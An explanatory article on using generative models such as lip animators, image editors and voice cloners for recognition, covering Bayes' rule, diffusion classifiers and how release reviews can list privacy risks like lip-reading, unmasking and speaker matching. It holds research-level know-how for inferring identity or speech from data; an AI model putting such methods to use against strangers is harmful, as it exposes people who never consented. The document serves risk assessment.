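# Using generative models to recognize people and speech, and why release reviews miss it

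## Generating and recognizing: how one model can do both

Generative models are programs that produce data, such as images, video, speech or text. Many of them also help recognize what is in data that someone else has recorded. For example, a lip animator is a generative model that takes recorded speech and a still picture of a mouth, and produces a video of that mouth speaking the words. Like most generative models, it works from a condition, which in this case is the speech and for an image generator is usually a caption. A lip-reader takes silent video of a mouth and returns the words. It is a recognition model, which is any model that takes data and returns a label, a transcript, a measurement or an identity.

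*SynthVSR* (Liu, Lakomkin and colleagues, 2023), from Meta and the University of Surrey, used a lip animator to improve a lip-reading model. Such models normally learn from transcribed video, and the largest public collection in English holds less than 500 hours. Transcribed sound recordings are far more plentiful. The group ran 3,652 hours of them through the animator to produce the same amount of mouth video with matching transcripts. Training the lip-reading model on this video together with real footage substantially reduced its errors.

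Lip-reading models can also help train talking-face generators. *Seeing What You Said* (2023) describes a generator whose training included a penalty whenever a lip-reading model could not recover the words from the generated lips. According to the paper, earlier work had focused on picture quality and synchronization and had hardly considered whether the lips were readable. A realistic talking face therefore may not carry much information about the words, but a developer who trains a generator with a lip-reading model is deliberately adding that information.

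Inverse use means using a generative model, or its output, to infer the condition from the data. Here, that means inferring the words from the lip movements.

### Bayes' rule

A generative model captures the likelihood p(x|c), which is how probable the data x is given the condition c. Recognition needs p(c|x), which is how probable the condition is given the data. The two can differ greatly. Liu and colleagues mention that "word" and "world" look ambiguous on the lips. A mouth movement may fit "word" very well, so that its likelihood is high, yet leave the chance that the speaker said "word" no better than even because it fits "world" just as well.

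Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

p(c|x) = p(x|c) × p(c) / [sum of p(x|c′) × p(c′) over all candidates c′]

The term p(c) is the prior, the probability of the condition before anyone looks at the data. The sum in the denominator covers every candidate on the list and makes the results add up to 1. The result for each candidate, p(c|x), is the posterior. If all candidates have the same prior, the priors cancel and only the likelihoods matter. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) uses this form to turn image generators into classifiers.

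Suppose a photograph has two possible captions, "a fox" and "a dog", with equal priors. The probability of any exact arrangement of pixels is tiny, so people work with its natural logarithm. If the log-likelihood of the photograph is -1000 under "a fox" and -1003 under "a dog", the difference is 3, so the photograph is e³, or about 20, times as probable under "a fox". Because the priors are equal, the posterior odds are also about 20 to 1, and the posterior probability of "a fox" is about 20/21, or 0.95.

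The result depended on a difference of three units in a thousand. If the model had put the first figure at -1005, an error of half a percent, the odds would have been about 7 to 1 for the dog. Exact likelihoods are also impractical to compute for diffusion models, which include many image generators, so a computable bound has to be used instead. The calculation also considers only the listed candidates, so given a photograph of a toaster, it would still divide all the probability between fox and dog.

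The prior matters most when the likelihoods are close. If the speaker's lip movements fit "word" and "world" equally well, a lip-reader has to use the rest of the sentence to decide which one was said, so a lip-reader who knows ordinary English well will do better than one who doesn't.

The idea that to generate is to understand is much older than these models. In the 1950s Halle and Stevens proposed that a listener recognizes speech by internally constructing a candidate and checking it against the sound, a scheme called analysis by synthesis. *Analysis by Synthesis* (Bever and Poeppel, 2010) traces its history. Bell, Fujisaki and colleagues (1961), in *Reduction of Speech Spectra by Analysis-by-Synthesis Techniques*, turned the scheme into a machine procedure that compared recorded speech spectra with spectra synthesized inside the analyzer. Classifiers that apply Bayes' rule to a model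 of the data, such as naive Bayes, are called generative classifiers. Hinton (2006), in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, argued that a network should model images before it learns labels, because an image contains far more information than a label. On one version of a standard test with handwritten digits, training in this order gave an error rate of about 1.12%, compared with 1.6% for the best published network trained on labels alone.

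### Four routes from generator to recognizer

Bayes' rule is only the most direct way across. In practice people convert generators by four routes.

1. Scoring candidate labels. The user lists possible captions and computes how well each accounts for the image, as with the fox and the dog. Li and colleagues did this zero-shot, that is, without training the model on examples of the task. The method needs numbers from inside the model, which a website that returns only finished pictures does not supply.

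2. Prompting or fine-tuning. The user gets the model to give its answer in the form it already produces. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, gave Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro some instruction tuning, a short extra training run that teaches a model to follow a task format. Asked for the skateboards in a photograph, the tuned model paints them pure yellow, and simple code reads off where the yellow is.

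3. Training a recognizer on generated data, as in *SynthVSR*. The generator supplies only practice material, and the recognizer keeps working after access to the generator ends. Buitrago, Gálvez and Hernando (2026), in *Improving Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Synthetic Visual Data Augmentation*, took this route to a Catalan speech recognizer that uses both sound and lips. No labeled Catalan video existed, so they animated still photographs with Catalan recordings.

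4. Generating a guess at what is hidden. The user supplies a clue, such as a voice, and the model produces the missing thing, such as a face. The generator here runs in its ordinary direction, with the clue as the condition. What makes this an inverse use is that someone treats the output as evidence about a real person. The output is a sample of what would be plausible given the clue, and it can look equally sharp whether the clue settles the matter or hardly bears on it.

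### Perception, attribute inference and de-anonymization

Most of what a converted generator can recognize does not involve identifying individuals. In a photograph of a woman at a café table, for example, it can find the chair, estimate how far away it is and mark which pixels belong to a person. One of the tests that Gabeur and colleagues used, a set of street scenes called Cityscapes, has 19 classes, including "person", "road" and "sky". A model can do well on it without being able to tell one person from another.

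Attribute inference is guessing a personal characteristic, such as age, sex, accent or location, from data that does not state it. Guessing that the woman is about forty, or that the café is in Lisbon, is attribute inference. De-anonymization is linking data to a particular person after someone has removed or hidden the identifying details. Matching the picture to the woman's name even if the photographer had blurred her face would be an example.

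De-anonymization needs something to match against, such as named photographs, known recordings or signed texts. It also needs much stronger evidence than choosing between two captions does. Suppose that one of 100,000 equally likely people wrote an unsigned letter, and that the letter is 20 times as probable under one person's style as under anybody else's. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this person wrote it is about 0.0002, or one in 5,000, whereas the same ratio gave a posterior of 0.95 with two captions. Reaching 0.95 here would require a log-likelihood gap of about 14.5 instead of 3.

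Attributes can close much of that gap. Suppose the letter reveals a regional dialect that one person in a hundred shares and an occupation that one in fifty shares. If the two are independent, 20 candidates remain, and the same ratio of 20 now gives a slightly better than even chance that the suspect wrote it. This assumes that both guesses were right; a wrong one would drop the real author from the list. Still, a model that only guesses attributes may provide most of the information needed to name someone.

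Lip-reading counts as perception under these definitions because it recovers what a person said, not a characteristic or an identity. Yet reading a private conversation from across the street is a worse intrusion than guessing the speaker's accent. The categories are based on what somebody concludes, so the harm has to be judged separately.

### Inverse use and model inversion

Model inversion, an established term in computer security, sounds like inverse use but means extracting training data, or something close to it, from a trained model. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) defines it as using a trained model and some prior knowledge to search for a reverse mapping that recovers the training data or privacy-sensitive characteristics the model represents.

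The following accounts of model inversion all take the training data as the target, but they differ on how exactly it must be recovered. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes model inversion as rebuilding a representative of a class, meaning an image that resembles the training images without reproducing any of them. *Model Inversion Attacks* also counts recovering individual examples, though rarely a whole training set. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) discusses extracting training data from diffusion models under the same heading.

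MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces* reports an experiment by Ryan Webster and colleagues at the University of Caen Normandy. The team generated faces with an older type of image generator, then used a separate face recognition program to look for the same people among the training photographs. In many cases the program found several photographs of a real person who appeared to match a supposedly invented face. Those people were at risk because their pictures were in the training set. Inverse use instead puts at risk whoever appears in the video, recording or text that a user supplies later, and the developer may never have held any data about that person.

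The usual remedies therefore do not address inverse use. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that NIST recommends combining with practical tests, limits how much anyone can learn from a model about each record in its training set. It does not protect a stranger whose lips someone films later. Deleting a person's photographs from the training data does not protect that person either, because a lip-reading model or an age estimator works on people who were not in its training data.

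MIT Technology Review also describes how Jan Kautz's team at Nvidia stopped image-recognition networks partway through their processing and re-created the input picture from the numbers at that point. A phone might, for example, half process a photograph and send the result to a remote server. Recovering the photograph exposes the phone's user even if the training set contained none of that user's pictures. This makes the technique close to generating a guess at what is hidden.

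The term "attribute inference" can also mislead a reviewer. NIST uses it for an attack that extracts a sensitive attribute of the training set when the attacker already knows some of the other features. A developer could test thoroughly for that attack and still not know whether the model can guess a stranger's age from their voice.

### Release reviews

In a release review, a developer assesses a model's risks before releasing it. Developers publish part of the review as a system card or model card. In the card for its language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic describes its own evaluations of the model's characteristics, capabilities and safety before public deployment, and its decision to release the model. A review can also change what the public gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms, and the form for general use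 has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

California's Senate Bill 53 makes some of this compulsory (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement.

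In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that under California's law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. They add that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. However, the law covers only general-purpose models. It does not require the developer of a program that only animates lips to produce a transparency report or to review how the program could be used for lip-reading.

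## Listing a model's inverse uses before release

The developer of a lip animator can find its most worrying inverse use, lip-reading, with a sheet of paper: write down what goes in and what comes out, then swap the two. A release review can begin by doing the same for any model:

1. Write down every condition the model accepts. Include optional ones, such as a speaking-rate setting, and any that only programmers see, such as an embedding (a list of numbers that stands for a voice, face or text, so that similar items lie close together).
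2. Write down every output, including by-products such as probabilities.
3. Reverse each pair. Suppose the output were a recording of a real person, and ask what somebody would learn by recovering the condition.
4. Read each pair forwards as well, to catch guesses at what is hidden. If the condition could be a trace of a real person and the output something that person has kept back, the pair goes on the list.
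5. Keep the tasks that reveal something about a person who did not agree to it, usually someone other than the user.
6. Record what access users will have, and which of the four routes it opens.

A model with four conditions and two outputs has only eight pairs, so step 5 takes most of the work. *Privy* (2025), a worksheet for foreseeing the privacy risks of AI products, has some useful categories for that step. They include identification, physiognomy (inferring personality or emotion from physical features) and surveillance, which includes lip-reading.

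### Access and routes

In the table, "open" means that the access is enough by itself to use a route, and "helps" means that it makes the route easier for someone who already has another kind of access.

| Access | Scoring candidate labels | Prompting or fine-tuning | Training a recognizer on generated data | Guessing what is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Closed | Open (prompting) | Small scale | Open for clues the chat accepts |
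| Image-editing interface | Closed | Open (prompting) | Small scale | Open |
| Probability scores | Open if they cover the user's own data | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Fine-tuning | Mostly closed | Open | Helps | Helps |
| Downloadable weights | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Bulk generation | Crude substitute | Helps | Open | Helps |

Chat and editing interfaces don't return the numbers needed for scoring. An interface that reports probabilities only for words the model has just written can't be used to score a letter somebody else wrote. Fine-tuning services mostly prevent scoring too, though one that reports the model's error on the user's own files provides a rough score. Releasing the weights makes scoring fully possible, because the user can compute any number the model can produce. A user who can generate in bulk can produce examples for every candidate and see which are closest to the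 real recording, which is a crude form of analysis by synthesis.

Anyone with a chat window can prompt the model. In an editing interface, the answer can also be a picture, like the yellow skateboards that Gabeur and colleagues got from their tuned model, although an untuned editor may follow such a request less well. Probability scores show how likely one answer is relative to others under the model, and bulk access lets a user ask the same question about thousands of photographs. Fine-tuning makes these uses possible even where the chat version refuses. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning can override a model's safeguards even if the user means no harm. Downloadable weights allow both prompting and fine-tuning.

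Training a recognizer takes a lot of data. *SynthVSR* uses so much generated video that a website returning ten seconds at a time would have to produce about 1.3 million clips to match it. Chat and editing interfaces therefore allow only small training sets, while bulk generation or access to the model's weights removes that limit. Probability scores help a user discard bad examples, and fine-tuning can make the generated material look more like the footage the recognizer will be used on.

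A user can guess at something hidden only if the interface accepts the clue. A chat window may take a written description of a suspect, and an image editor takes a photograph of a covered face. With access to scores, the user can rank several guesses. Bulk generation shows how much the guesses vary. If fifty faces generated from one voice look like fifty different people, the voice did little to narrow down the face. Fine-tuning can improve the guesses for a kind of clue the model already accepts. A user who has the weights can also add a kind of clue that the developer never offered. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports doing this for voice samples with one extra layer. The list of conditions for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, is therefore never quite complete.

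A model's size also matters because it affects who can run a copy on their own hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice cloner that runs on a laptop or a phone. A developer can limit or block people who use a model through its servers, but cannot see what someone does with a copy at home.

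The reviewers need at least as much access as the eventual users. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get only "black-box" access, meaning they can query a model and read its output. An evaluator with only this access cannot test scoring on a model whose weights the developer is about to publish.

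### A talking-face generator

Suppose the generator takes recorded speech, a still picture and an emotion setting, and produces a video.

- Video to words is lip-reading.
- Video to voice is a guess at how a silent speaker sounds.
- Video to emotion is attribute inference.
- Video to still picture reveals almost nothing, since the video already shows the face. The reviewer can cross it off.

Lip-reading exposes people who are filmed without sound, for instance through a window or by a security camera. If the generator is available only on a website that makes one clip at a time, there are few practical ways to use it for lip-reading. Bulk generation or downloadable weights would let someone train a lip-reading model, and weights would also let them score candidate sentences against the footage. Prompting the generator for a transcript would not work, because it outputs only a moving mouth.

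Reviewers can test this by training two identical lip-reading models, one on real footage and the other on the same footage plus as much generated video as a user could obtain. They can then compare the models' word error rates (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) on silent recordings of volunteers who appear in neither model's training data. A lower rate for the second model would show that the generated video helps.

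### An image editor

An image editor takes a photograph and an instruction and returns an altered photograph. Recovering the original from an altered picture means undoing a blur, a mask or a black bar. Going from a picture to the words that describe it can mean estimating a person's age or where they are standing. The most serious entry on the list comes from using the editor in its normal direction, to turn a photograph of a covered face into one of an uncovered face.

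In January 2026, users of X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to "unmask" a US immigration agent who had shot a woman dead in Minneapolis, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). The generated face spread along with a name of unclear origin. Angry people then targeted at least two men with that name, a gun-shop owner in Missouri and a newspaper publisher, neither of whom had any link to the shooting. PolitiFact called the generated faces fictional.

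The people at risk include masked protesters, witnesses whose faces a newspaper has blurred, and strangers who look like an invented face or share a name attached to it. A reviewer who removed "unmasking" from the list because the model can't really do it would have missed that people tried it anyway.

An editing interface makes prompting and guessing possible. To test it, the reviewer uses photographs of volunteers who have agreed to have their faces covered, and records how often the editor complies with requests to uncover them. The reviewer then uses a face recognition program to compare each generated face with the volunteer and with other people of similar age, sex and coloring. If the volunteer matches no better than the others, the editor is inventing the face. Bystanders are still at risk in that case, and the risk is greater if the editor complies often.

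### A voice-cloning model

Clark and colleagues' model produces speech from text, settings for quality and speaking rate, and either a sample recording or a speaker embedding of 192 numbers.

- Speech to text is transcription.
- Speech to speaker embedding is a way to recognize whose voice it is.
- Speech to sample recording could reveal something about the room or microphone, since the samples carry recording conditions as well as identity.

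Many of the parts needed to recognize people and speech come with generative models. Clark and colleagues trained a separate encoder to turn a recording into the 192 numbers. Anyone who has that encoder can compare two voices without converting anything, so a reviewer has to check whether the download includes it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a voice cloner that needs three seconds of speech. One of its tokenizers, which turn sound into codes, was first trained on speech recognition. Its word error rate in an English transcription test was 7.5%, and rose to 10.4% after further training made the codes keep more acoustic detail. The team released the tokenizer along with the models.

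A voice cloner could be used to identify anonymous callers, unnamed radio sources, and anyone else whose recorded voice could be matched to a named recording. Someone with the model's weights can score an anonymous recording using each candidate speaker's voice as a label. They have much less to work with if the cloner is behind a website that returns only audio.

A reviewer can test how well a voice cloner recognizes speakers by recording volunteers twice, on different days and with different microphones, and counting how often the model or its encoder picks the right person from a growing list of candidates. The reviewer should also run a system built only for speaker recognition on the same recordings, for comparison. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* used three speaker-verification networks to grade its clones, so a voice cloner's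 encoder may add little to the recognition tools already available.

### How the list goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to copy the advertised features. A product page for a voice cloner will mention reading text aloud in any voice but not the encoder. Working from the technical documentation avoids some of these omissions. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) conjectures that people who build AI systems often miss harms because they fail to imagine them. There is some evidence that prompting helps. In *Farsight* (2024), participants listed harms from one AI application, practiced with a tool for envisioning harms, and then listed harms from another application. With the two versions of the Farsight tool, they named on average 2.42 and 3.00 more harms the second time. But the two applications were different, and the extra harms weren't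 necessarily worth testing.

A list can also cover only the model's own behavior and omit what others can build from its outputs. A lip animator never returns a transcript, so a reviewer who only queries it will find nothing wrong. The fix is to add an entry for a large archive of outputs and ask what someone could train on it.

A list can also fail by being so long that nobody tests anything on it. In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) found 127 privacy threats in one chatbot that answers employees' questions about topics such as vacation days. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as enough for most outside evaluations. To cover all 127 threats in that time, an evaluator would have to handle more than six a day. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had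 less than a week.

### Ranking the entries

The usual formula, as EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) gives it, is likelihood times severity. (The EDPB is the board of European data protection regulators.) For inverse uses, the following scale is enough:

| Score | Severity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reveals what any onlooker could see | Needs access that users will not have |
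| 2 | Reveals a minor characteristic, such as an accent | Needs rare skill or a large budget |
| 3 | Reveals private speech or a sensitive characteristic | Researchers have done something similar with the access users will have |
| 4 | Names somebody, or seems to | Any user can try it |

Reviewers should multiply the plausibility and severity scores and test the uses with the highest products first, but they should test every use with a severity of 4, whatever its product. Plausibility means that someone could try the task and act on the answer, even if the answer is wrong. Unmasking with an image editor scores 16, matching voices with a released encoder scores 12, lip-reading with an open-weight talking-face generator scores 9, and finding the furniture in a photograph scores 4.

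Multiplying ranks like this is crude. If the voice cloner is available only through a website and its encoder stays private, the score for voice matching drops to 4 × 1, the same as the furniture entry. The exception for severity keeps voice matching on the test list, in line with the EDPB's view that a very severe risk may be unacceptable even when it is unlikely. When entries tie, the one that exposes more people, or that exposes children, patients or migrants, should go first.

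### Privacy threat modeling and impact assessments

Looking for unintended uses is an established practice. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) describes LINDDUN as one of the most widely used frameworks for privacy threat modeling, which means working out how a system's design could compromise privacy. LINDDUN is an acronym for seven types of threat, including linking, identifying and data disclosure. An analyst diagrams how data moves through a system and checks each movement against all seven.

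Liao and colleagues extended LINDDUN to generative AI with six attacker models, all of which concern leaks among users, the system, the companies that train it and other software agents. An analyst using the extension would find a voice app that keeps its users' recordings, or a chatbot whose operator infers customers' characteristics from their questions. The analyst would probably miss a lip-reader that somebody trains on downloaded video, because neither the lip-reader nor the person it watches is in the diagram of the system being analyzed. LINDDUN would work well on a new diagram that included the lip-reader, but the analyst would have to think of the lip-reader first. Liao and colleagues tried their extension on a second system, an AI assistant, and did not need to add any threat characteristics. Since both systems were assistants, this is weak evidence that the extension would suit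 generators of faces or voices.

A data protection impact assessment starts from an organization's own handling of personal data. The EDPB's template has fields for the data, the purposes and any secondary uses of the same data. Filling it in would reveal a plan to train on scraped photographs or reuse customers' voice samples. But the developer does not list a stranger's face that a user supplies after downloading the model.

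France's data protection regulator, CNIL, comes closer. In *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024), it expects an assessment for general-purpose models that involve personal data because nobody can list all their uses, and it mentions risks to people affected by later use. Its list of AI risks includes fictitious content about real people, which would cover an invented face that users pass off as a masked agent's, but the list has no matching entry for a correct identification. Where the later use is unclear, CNIL says the developer can assess only the development phase, leaving the rest to whoever deploys the system. That could be someone who downloads a model to read a neighbor's lips and is unlikely to file an assessment.

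## Scoring candidate labels with an image generator

Researchers have mostly scored candidate labels with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture, anywhere from a faint grain to almost pure static. A neural network learns to predict the added noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a new picture, the software starts with pure static and a caption, then removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a picture remains.

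The caption helps because it narrows down what could be under the noise. A blurred orange patch might be fur or brick. Given the caption "a fox", the network predicts fur. If the photograph does show a fox, this slightly improves the network's estimate of the noise, and the classifier measures that improvement.

### From noise to a label

1. Write a caption for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a fox" and "a photo of a dog".
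2. Choose a noise level and a random noise pattern, and add the noise to the photograph.
3. Have the network predict the noise under each caption, and record the squared error of each prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at many noise levels, and average the errors for each caption.
5. Pick the caption with the lowest average.

After N rounds, the score of caption c is

error(c) = (1/N) × Σ ‖εᵢ − ε̂(xᵢ, c)‖²

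where εᵢ is the noise added in round i, xᵢ is the noisy picture and ε̂(xᵢ, c) is the network's prediction of the noise under that caption. The double bars with the exponent mean squaring the difference at every point of the picture and adding up the squares. The noisy picture itself is xᵢ = √aᵢ × x + √(1 − aᵢ) × εᵢ, where aᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the photograph x survives.

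Bayes' rule requires log p(x|c) rather than a squared error. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every path by which noise could have turned into this photograph, so diffusion models train on a lower bound instead, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Apart from a small term and a constant that is the same for every caption, this bound is the negative of a weighted sum of the squared errors, so a lower error means a higher bound.

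The substitution is inexact in two ways. The gap between the bound and the true value may differ from caption to caption, and Li and colleagues replaced the proper weights with equal ones. With a diffusion model trained with the categories of ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, equal weights gave 77.5% accuracy and the proper weights gave 71.6%. The mathematics therefore explains why the score might work, but the reason to use it is that it does well in tests. Ranking the labels by their errors is safer than converting the errors into probabilities.

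Every caption should be tested with the same noise. Suppose that under one noise pattern the error is 0.412 for "fox" and 0.415 for "dog", and under another it is 0.287 and 0.291. "Fox" has the lower error both times, but someone who tested "fox" on the first pattern and "dog" on the second would choose "dog". Li and colleagues saw this when they compared the captions "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog. The errors varied a lot between patterns, but the difference between the two captions was much steadier.

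Accuracy also depends on how much noise is added to the picture. The caption has little effect on the network's output when the noise is very light, because the picture is still clear, but under very heavy noise the output depends on the caption rather than on what remains of the picture. Li and colleagues found that the best single noise level was in the middle, but that using levels spaced evenly across the whole range was more accurate still.

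### The two papers of March 2023

Two groups published the method in the same month. Li and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator, with CLIP, a recognition model trained to match pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion correctly labeled 61.4% of 2,000 ImageNet photographs. A small version of CLIP scored 58.2%, and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a much stronger open version, scored 76.8%. Across eight sets of photographs, the generator beat the small CLIP on seven and OpenCLIP on none. The narrow wins over the small CLIP are weak evidence that the generator is better at recognition, because the models were trained on different data and, for each set, the group chose between two ways of measuring the error.

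*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) compares Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a large CLIP model. The table gives some of the results, in percent correct.

| Test | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 61.9 | 75.1 |
| Tiny pictures in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.6 |
| Digits in house numbers | 62.7 | 13.4 | 21.5 |
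| Shape, where the texture misleads | 84.4 | 72.5 | 51.6 |
| Shape and color, caption covers both objects | 100 | 85 | 54 |
| Color and position, caption covers both objects | 72 | 53 | 49 |

Imagen used pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. When Clark and Jaini shrank the ImageNet photographs to that size for CLIP too, CLIP's score fell to 63.4%, about level with the generators. The results on house numbers suggest that a generator's strengths carry over to recognition, since Imagen is good at drawing legible text and Stable Diffusion was poor at it.

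The shape test uses photographs altered so that, for example, a cat has the skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but many recognition models label it an elephant. Clark and Jaini believe that learning to remove noise makes a model rely less on texture. Shrinking the pictures for Imagen may also have blurred some of the texture, but Stable Diffusion worked at 512 by 512 pixels and still did far better than CLIP.

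The last two rows test attribute binding, or connecting a property to the right object. The pictures showed two simple objects, such as a yellow sphere and a gray cube, and the models chose between the correct caption and one with the properties swapped. Guessing would give 50%. CLIP could detect that a picture contained something yellow and a sphere, but not that the sphere was yellow. Imagen could match properties to objects, at least when the caption described both objects. When the caption described only one, Imagen's accuracy on shape and color fell to 66–73%, often because it chose the color of the larger object.

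Li and colleagues found a smaller advantage on Winoground, a test with pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". Stable Diffusion got 38.5% of the pairs right and OpenCLIP got 33.0%. Guessing gives 25%, and people score 89.5%. The two models use the same text encoder, the component that turns a caption into numbers, so the difference probably comes from how they relate words to parts of the picture.

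### Cost and a faster method

The computer has to repeat the work for every caption. For photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, Li and colleagues made 25 noise predictions for each breed, then 225 more for each of the best five. The total of 2,050 predictions took 18 seconds per photograph on one graphics card. An ImageNet photograph, with 1,000 candidate labels, took about 1,000 seconds. Clark and Jaini cut the number of predictions by a factor of up to 1,000 by sharing the noise between captions and dropping unlikely captions early, but still concluded that their classifier was not practical.

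*A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the earlier method took 1,133 seconds per ImageNet photograph on the group's hardware. The group's new method took 0.03 seconds and raised accuracy from 61.40% to 71.44%. The group first spent about 28 hours generating 240 pictures for each of the 1,000 categories. DINOv2, a separate recognition model, turned each picture into an embedding, and the group recorded the average and spread of the embeddings in each category. To classify a photograph, the method computes its DINOv2 embedding, then uses a short calculation to find the category that fits best.

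In this method, DINOv2 recognizes the object in the photograph, using example images of each label that the generator supplies. The generator never receives the photograph. The 71.44% therefore shows that a generator can illustrate 1,000 categories well enough for a good recognition model to tell them apart, not that an image generator recognizes objects better than Li and colleagues had found. The method is closer to training a recognizer on generated data than to scoring labels with the generator.

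The generator and DINOv2 both affect accuracy. Qi and colleagues got higher accuracy with better generators. But when Li and colleagues trained an ordinary network on pictures from Stable Diffusion, without anything like DINOv2, it reached only 18.9% on ImageNet. The two studies used different generators and prompts, so DINOv2 may not account for the whole gap. The generated pictures also limited the faster method's accuracy. Replacing just one of the 240 in each category with a real photograph raised it to 76.2%.

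### Work in 2025 and 2026

Later tests suggest that the early results on composition are less general than they looked. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 33 tasks. The generators did well at judging where objects were, but CLIP models were usually better at recognizing and counting them. Stable Diffusion 3, which draws complicated scenes better than its predecessors, averaged 39%, against 43% for the older versions.

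The group's explanation is that a generator classifies best on images like those it generates. Stable Diffusion 3 did well on its own images, but its accuracy on color and position tasks fell by 33 to 40% when the images came from the older versions. The group removed much of its weakness on real photographs by using a small labeled sample to decide which noise levels to weight most heavily. The model already contained the necessary information, but weighting all noise levels equally had hidden it. Reweighting raised accuracy on one attribute-binding test from 63% to 98%.

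*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) traces other mistakes to the score itself, which adds up errors over the whole picture and so gives large areas more weight than small ones. In scenes with several objects, Stable Diffusion 2 rejected a wrong caption 95% of the time when the mistake was about the largest object, but only 59% when it was about a smaller one. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from almost 100% to 77%. Changing the texture of the background lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy from 91% to 72%, and OpenCLIP's from 98% to 90%.

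That seems to contradict *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* by Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), who trained generators from scratch on labeled data and found them less likely than ordinary classifiers to rely on misleading clues. One of their five tests asks whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Few blond men appear in the training pictures, so ordinary classifiers learn to use the person's sex as a clue. On the group where accuracy was lowest, the ordinary classifier scored 50.5% and the generative one 69.4%, though an ordinary classifier trained on rebalanced data scored 68.9%. Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the generator's advantage to having to model the whole picture, which keeps it learning after it has found an easy clue.

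One study tested Stable Diffusion, which learned from web captions that may describe the background as well as the object, while the other tested generators trained from scratch with labels for one task. A general image generator therefore may not be as robust as one trained for classification.

Speed has improved most with autoregressive models, which cut a picture into pieces and predict each piece from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives a likelihood in a single pass. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories with 89 times less computation, but its classifier was less robust to unfamiliar pictures. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk,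 2026) had a model predict the pieces in 20 random orders and averaged the results. This method reached 81.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.2% for a diffusion model and 82.7% for a version of DINOv2 trained on the same pictures, and was up to 25 times faster than the diffusion model.

A generator trained for the purpose can come close to a good recognition model, but it knows only the categories in its training labels. Scoring with a general text-to-image model, which accepts any caption, is still slow and usually less accurate than OpenCLIP. *Noise Matters* (2025) improved accuracy by learning better noise patterns from labeled examples, but still needed hours of computing time on 32 graphics processors. *Frequency-Enhanced Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the same lowest-error rule beyond photographs, using it to recognize actions from recordings of how a person's joints move,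 and needs only one noise level.

### Using the method in a release review

To score captions with a diffusion model, a reviewer needs either its weights or access that lets them choose the noise and read the network's prediction.

A positive result shows that the model contains information that separates the listed labels on the test pictures, but not where in the picture that information came from. For example, a generator that correctly sorts photographs of volunteers into "a person in their twenties" and "a person in their sixties" may be responding to the furniture. The reviewer can check this by photographing both groups in the same room, and should run OpenCLIP on the same pictures to see whether the generator does anything that a free tool doesn't do faster.

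Success with ages or objects is also weak evidence that the method can identify people by name. At roughly one second per caption, comparing a photograph with 100,000 names would take about 28 hours. A name would presumably help the network only if its training data linked that name to pictures of the person. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, notes that these classifiers do better on concepts common in the training data, so famous people are probably easier to identify than private ones.

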